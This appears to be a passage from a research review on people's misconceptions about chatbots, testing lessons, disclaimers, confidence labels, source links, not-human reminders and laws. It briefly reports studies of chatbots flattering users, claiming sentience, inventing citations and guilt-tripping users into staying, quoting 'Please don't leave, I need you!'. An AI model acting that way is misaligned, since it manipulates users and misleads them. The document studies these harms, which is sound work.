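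Interactive lessons don't always work better than static ones. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive simulations with static material, using questions on four AI topics. The simulations improved overall scores on three topics, but the static material also produced some gains, and which worked better depended on the topic.

### Did any lesson correct a measured error?

None of these lessons began by finding out what each learner believed. The Estonian text, the three videos and the role-playing game all taught general knowledge. The Australian messages came from discussions between researchers and six members of the public. The French workshop came closest to targeting a measured problem, because an earlier study had found that pupils of that age often failed to choose good prompts or challenge poor answers. But that problem was a lack of skill rather than a mistaken belief,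 and every pupil received the same workshop.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes lessons that suit users' existing knowledge and correct their misconceptions, but does not test them. No published trial seems to have compared lessons about AI matched to people's own errors with a standard lesson, though it would be easy to miss a small one.

The nearest equivalent is a study of psychology myths, *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025). In it, 375 adults rated 16 false statements, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Each person explained why they believed the statement they had rated highest. A third of them then discussed it with a chatbot that was given their explanation and argued against the myth over three rounds. Another third read a textbook-style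 passage about their myth, and the rest chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

Average belief in the chosen myth fell from around 90 to 51 after the matched conversation, 61 after the passage and 86 after the unrelated chat. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the conversation reduced belief by 9.8 points more than the passage did, or about 0.3 standard deviations. The gap was 12.2 points at ten days and 8.1 points at two months, though the two-month gap could be due to chance.

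This experiment shows what a conversation about a person's particular reasons adds. It can't show how much it helps to match a lesson to a person's error, because the passage also addressed each reader's strongest myth. But correcting one myth had no detectable effect on belief in the other 15. If beliefs about AI behave the same way, a lesson on how chatbots produce text may do little for someone who mistakenly thinks a chatbot remembers every past conversation.

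### The missing trial

A trial of lessons matched to each person's errors would start with questions about one named chatbot, such as whether it can cite a court case that doesn't exist. People would rate their confidence in their answers and could answer "don't know", and the researchers would enrol those who were confidently wrong about at least one question. Half would get a ten-minute lesson on their own errors, and the other half a ten-minute lesson on the most common errors.

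The two lessons would need to match in length, amount of practice and number of reminders, to avoid the problem of the extra mailings in the smoking trials. A stricter comparison would give each person in the second group a lesson written for somebody else.

A week later, and again after two months, everyone would use the chatbot on tasks where the researchers knew which answers were right. The main outcome would be d′, because it would not improve if people merely became more suspicious. The researchers would also record whether people opened the sources, and would repeat the original questions to see whether any change in behaviour came with a change in belief.

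The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, is roughly:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

A modest effect would be 0.2, slightly less than the roughly 0.25 by which conversation beat the passage at two months in the psychology experiment. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 393 people per group. If a fifth dropped out, as in the group with the most dropouts in that experiment, the researchers would need to recruit about 490 per group, or 980 in all. A third group with no lesson, to show whether either lesson works, would bring the total to about 1,470.

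Enrolling everyone, whether or not they held a misconception, would require a larger trial. If only 60% of participants had an error to correct and the others gained nothing from matching, the average effect would shrink from 0.2 to 0.12, and each group would need about 1,090 people before allowing for dropouts. Using a single yes-or-no outcome would also require more participants. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of people who catch an invented citation would take about 1,560 people per group.

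These numbers are large for a classroom study but small for a company with millions of users, or for the kind of online panel that supplied most of the adults in these experiments. If matching added nothing, teachers could skip the assessment and give everyone the same lesson, leaving more time for practice.

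## Do warnings, reminders and redesigned products reduce the harm?

Some warnings and product changes lead people to accept fewer wrong answers from a chatbot, but the effects are modest, and several of these measures also make people reject right answers. There is no clear evidence that reminding people a chatbot isn't human reduces emotional dependence, and some researchers think the reminders could upset the most attached users.

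Like the rewritten pill labels, these safeguards act while someone is using the product. But most of the experiments lasted a single session and measured quiz answers or opinions of the chatbot, so they can't show whether the safeguards reduced harm outside the experiment.

### Disclaimers

Most big chatbot products display a permanent warning that they can make mistakes, but few users seem to believe otherwise. In the Ad Council's *GenAI Study*, a survey of more than 1,500 Americans, most people acknowledged that mistakes are common, although half trusted the results to some extent. A warning can still prompt people to be careful when it tells them something they already know, as a wet-floor sign does.

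The best evidence for such a nudge comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, the experiment with logic questions described earlier. In one version, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem. When their first answer differed from the advice, people accepted 44% of the wrong advice with the reminder and 56% without it. They also accepted slightly more of the right advice with the reminder, 71% compared with 66%.

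Few safeguards help in both directions, so this result needs to be replicated. Only about 100 people saw each version. Each person answered two logic questions, and final scores did not improve significantly. The benefit didn't clearly carry over to the experiment's estimation task. The researchers also note that people may learn to ignore a line they see every day.

A warning can also describe a specific failing. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. For some, a banner above the chat warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this harms relationships and well-being.

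Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither clearly made people less sure they had been in the right or more willing to apologize or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues see a gap between what people think of a chatbot and how much it influences them. The results on making amends support this, because the estimated effects were close to zero. The results on people's belief that they were in the right are less clear. The warnings reduced that belief by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as they reduced perceived objectivity (0.11). The reduction in that belief could be due to chance, but the true effect could also be as large as 0.2.

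*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, concludes that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, and cites *To Rely or Not to Rely?* as the most direct evidence. The banner experiment seems to fit that conclusion better, because the disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* did change what people accepted on the logic questions.

### Showing how sure the AI is

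A chatbot can also flag the answers it is least sure of. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I would answer it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's".

Smaller differences between phrases are less reliable. "I'm pretty sure it's" scored 52% and "I'm fairly sure it's" scored 68%, but the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. If so, the two phrases differ by only four judgements.

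Because a phrase like "I'm not sure" has such a strong effect, it matters a lot which answers the chatbot attaches it to. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and hedges on 20 of them, and people reject every hedged answer. If the hedges fall at random, people reject 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. If the chatbot hedges mostly on wrong answers, they might reject 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones. When rejecting a right answer is as harmful as accepting a wrong one, rejecting hedged answers helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If fewer than half are wrong, the hedges help only people who respond by checking the answer.

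Language models carry usable information about their own errors, as Steyvers and colleagues found, but training may discourage them from expressing it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that human raters often prefer confident-sounding replies, whether or not they are correct. It suggests changing training rewards to account for unwarranted certainty.

People also disagree about what numbers and labels mean. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about displays such as "85% confidence". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so there was no need to check again.

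In the same study, 5,151 people then saw chatbot answers about gardening, maths or medicine. Confidence and source displays had small effects on their opinions of the chatbot, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. This isn't much of a criticism of the displays, since nobody needs a confidence score for an answer they know to be wrong. A bigger limitation is that the experiment measured people's opinions, not whether they would have acted on the answer.

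Showing people more detail about an AI's uncertainty doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Shading the doubtful words in red made people agree with the AI more often, and a diagram showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step made them look things up less. No display reliably improved accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers used common methods of estimating uncertainty, which often overstate confidence in wrong answers.

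In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, similar highlighting had the opposite effect. The two experiments used different tasks and designs, so it's hard to say which result would hold in an ordinary chatbot.

### Links and check buttons

Links to sources did better in a controlled test. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, with answers from a fictional AI assistant that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to real and relevant pages, both or neither.

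The table puts these results beside those for the logic questions, with d′ calculated from the average acceptance rates.

| Task and safeguard | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, no safeguard | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Logic, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Logic, doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Logic, answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |
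| Facts, no links | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Facts, links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Facts, explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Facts, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The logic rows cover only people who first disagreed with the advice, so they aren't comparable with the rows on facts. The negative values arise because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which made the wrong answers sound more plausible.

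A safeguard with a better d′ can still do damage when the chatbot is usually right. If the logic results applied to 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them right, highlighting would stop people accepting about four wrong answers and about 11 right ones, though the drop for right answers could be chance. If the results for links held at the same accuracy, people would accept about five more right answers and two fewer wrong ones.

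Links also made people more confident when the assistant was wrong. When its answers had no explanations, average confidence in those cases was 5.43 out of 7 with links and 4.92 without. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link, while 45 clicked at least one every time they could. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

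In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot always supplied links, but these accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at other websites on all six questions and 63 never did, so making checking easier may mostly help people who already check.

Another approach is to make users check an answer before they continue. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar randomly assigned 477 people to a health assistant that was either very conversational or less so, and gave all of them false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. People found the more conversational version more credible. Some participants also saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, some could choose to click it, and some had no way to check.

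*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so. People who choose to check may be more doubtful to begin with, so the required button is the fairer test of how checking affects trust.

Every participant received false information, so the experiment can't show whether the button would also make people doubt true answers. The false claims were also easy to refute. A button that searches for evidence would probably help less with an obscure legal citation, because finding nothing could mean either that the case is invented or that the search was poor.

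### A safety signal that people misread

The padlock in web browsers became a familiar safety signal, but people misunderstood it as a sign that a site was honest. It meant only that the site used HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website so that eavesdroppers can't read it. A criminal's copy of a bank's login page can use HTTPS too.

Google redesigned Chrome's lock icon in 2016 after its research showed that many users misunderstood it, but in another Google study in 2021, only 11% of participants correctly understood its precise meaning. The FBI and other organizations had published guidance warning that the lock doesn't show a site is safe, according to Thurrott. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) announced that Chrome would replace the lock. The new icon was a variant of the "tune" symbol that apps use for settings. Vumetric's *Google Chrome will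 lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023) quotes Google calling the misunderstanding "not harmless" because nearly all phishing sites also showed the lock.

The 11% figure doesn't mean that the other 89% thought the lock guaranteed an honest site, since some probably had only a vague idea of what it meant. Google's case was stronger because it connected the misunderstanding to a harm, and because Google had first tried a redesign and then measured understanding again. But these announcements give no evidence that fewer people fell for phishing after the lock disappeared.

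The lock also became less informative as encryption spread. In 2013, 14% of the million most popular sites used HTTPS. By 2023, more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used it, according to TechSpot.

Source links in chatbots could become misleading, as the lock icon did. Some participants in the links experiment treated a missing link as a warning sign, which works only while unreliable answers tend to lack links. Warren and colleagues point out that chatbots can misrepresent a real source or cite one that doesn't exist. If every answer has links, users won't be able to judge accuracy by whether links are present, and people who think a link means "checked" will be wrong more often. Companies could test for this by asking users what the link, percentage or icon means, as Google did with the lock.

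### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Regular reminders that a chatbot is software are meant to make people less likely to depend on it. They cost almost nothing, and they make most sense when the chatbot gives the wrong impression, as in the delusion transcripts, where nearly every user's chatbot presented itself as sentient. In the UK trial, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot slightly increased people's belief that AI is conscious, so regular reminders might counteract such a gradual change.

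But few users seem to think that a chatbot is a person. Only 6% of Americans in the Searchlight survey chose the option that a human writes the replies. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argued in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that reminders may not work because users attached to a chatbot already know that it isn't human.

In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo describes how reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could do harm. Some people confide in chatbots because they expect software, unlike a person, not to judge or tease them. A reminder may reinforce that expectation and lead them to confide more, which tends to strengthen attachment. Reminders may also distress users who take comfort from a chatbot but feel sad that it isn't real. The most serious worry is that a reminder could increase suicidal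 thoughts in someone who feels they have nobody else.

These hypotheses come from research on attachment, not from trials of reminders. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want more research on how to word and time reminders. They accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

The experiment on flattering chatbots included a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The banner had no detectable effect on trust, on how understood and cared for people felt, or on what they thought about their conflict. This suggests that a plain reminder does little in a single conversation with someone who has no attachment to the chatbot. The experiment can't show whether the same words would help or upset someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year.

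A company could test whether reminders reduce harm by randomly varying whether and how often adult users of a companion app see them. Researchers would need to measure sadness soon after each reminder and dependence months later, because a reminder could reduce use by making the conversation unpleasant. They would also need to exclude people in crisis and stop the trial if distress rose.

### Changing how the chatbot talks

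A reminder above the chat can't do much if the chatbot keeps asking the user to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested replies to a user's goodbye, modelled on popular companion apps. One was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' reliance on companions, recommends that developers let conversations end naturally and avoid implying that the AI has needs the user must meet. Users should also be able to delete the AI's memories or leave without guilt.

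This advice doesn't depend on whether AI can have feelings. Even someone who thinks a chatbot might be conscious can object to a company designing it to make people feel guilty for logging off. Researchers still need to test whether the advice reduces dependence, but the UK trial gives it some support, because the chatbot's manner changed how attached people became.

Making factual answers less warm may lead people to accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues had a chatbot rewrite the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about 2.1 times as high for the warm version as for the neutral one. For right answers, the odds were 1.9 times as high, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. If both figures are accurate, a neutral tone would not help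 people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Companies may also find it hard to remove warmth by editing a few phrases. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth.

### Stating what the chatbot can't do

False beliefs about capabilities are easier to correct, because the company knows what its product can do. If a user asks a chatbot without web access to summarize a page, the best correction is for the chatbot to say plainly that it can't open links and ask the user to paste the text. In the chat logs described earlier, the chatbot gave such a refusal in only about a third of the conversations with impossible requests.

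A truthful refusal reaches the person who seems to hold the mistaken belief at the moment it matters, without a survey or a profile of the user. But it has to stay accurate. A refusal written into last year's model may be false after the product gains a new tool, and users who believed it would then ask for less than the product can do.

The belief that a chatbot looks up every answer needs a different approach, because it doesn't lead users to make impossible requests. The product could label each answer to show whether a search ran. A label such as "Written without a web search" can be checked and doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own confidence. Some users might still take "Written after a web search" as a guarantee that the answer is correct, so a company would have to test the labels with the same questions that exposed the problem with the padlock.

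In the Ad Council's survey, people gave the highest ratings to statements that described limitations without overemphasizing them. Such ratings can rule out wording that people find annoying or confusing, but they can't show which statement would stop someone from citing an invented case in a court filing.

### What the law requires

A New York law requires companion chatbots to tell users at least once every three hours that they aren't people. According to Higley, the reminder must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The repeated reminders will mostly reach heavy users. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, people used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, which is too little to reach the three-hour mark.

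The law therefore directs most of its reminders at the people most likely to be attached, the same people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about. The first half of the message corrects a belief that few people hold. The second half is closer to a belief measured in surveys, since 36% of people who use AI for emotional or social purposes agreed that it cares about their well-being. But the reminder would do little for a user who wrongly expects the companion to call for help in an emergency.

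California's SB 243, passed in October 2025, focuses on minors. It requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. A break reminder isn't meant to correct a belief, so it could reduce use even among people who understand what they are talking to. Users could also learn to dismiss it. For adults, the law requires a notice when a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. This ties the duty to a specific misconception, although a court would decide whether the duty applies by using a legal standard rather than a survey of users.

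The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach in Article 50, which requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Article 4 required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure their staff had enough AI literacy. A 2026 amendment changed parts of the Act, so the current duties may differ.

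As adopted, neither Article 4 nor Article 50 of the EU AI Act required companies to find out what their users misunderstand. A bank could comply with Article 50 by labelling its assistant as AI, and with Article 4 by training its employees. A customer who believes that the assistant looks up every answer in the bank's records would still believe that after reading the label.
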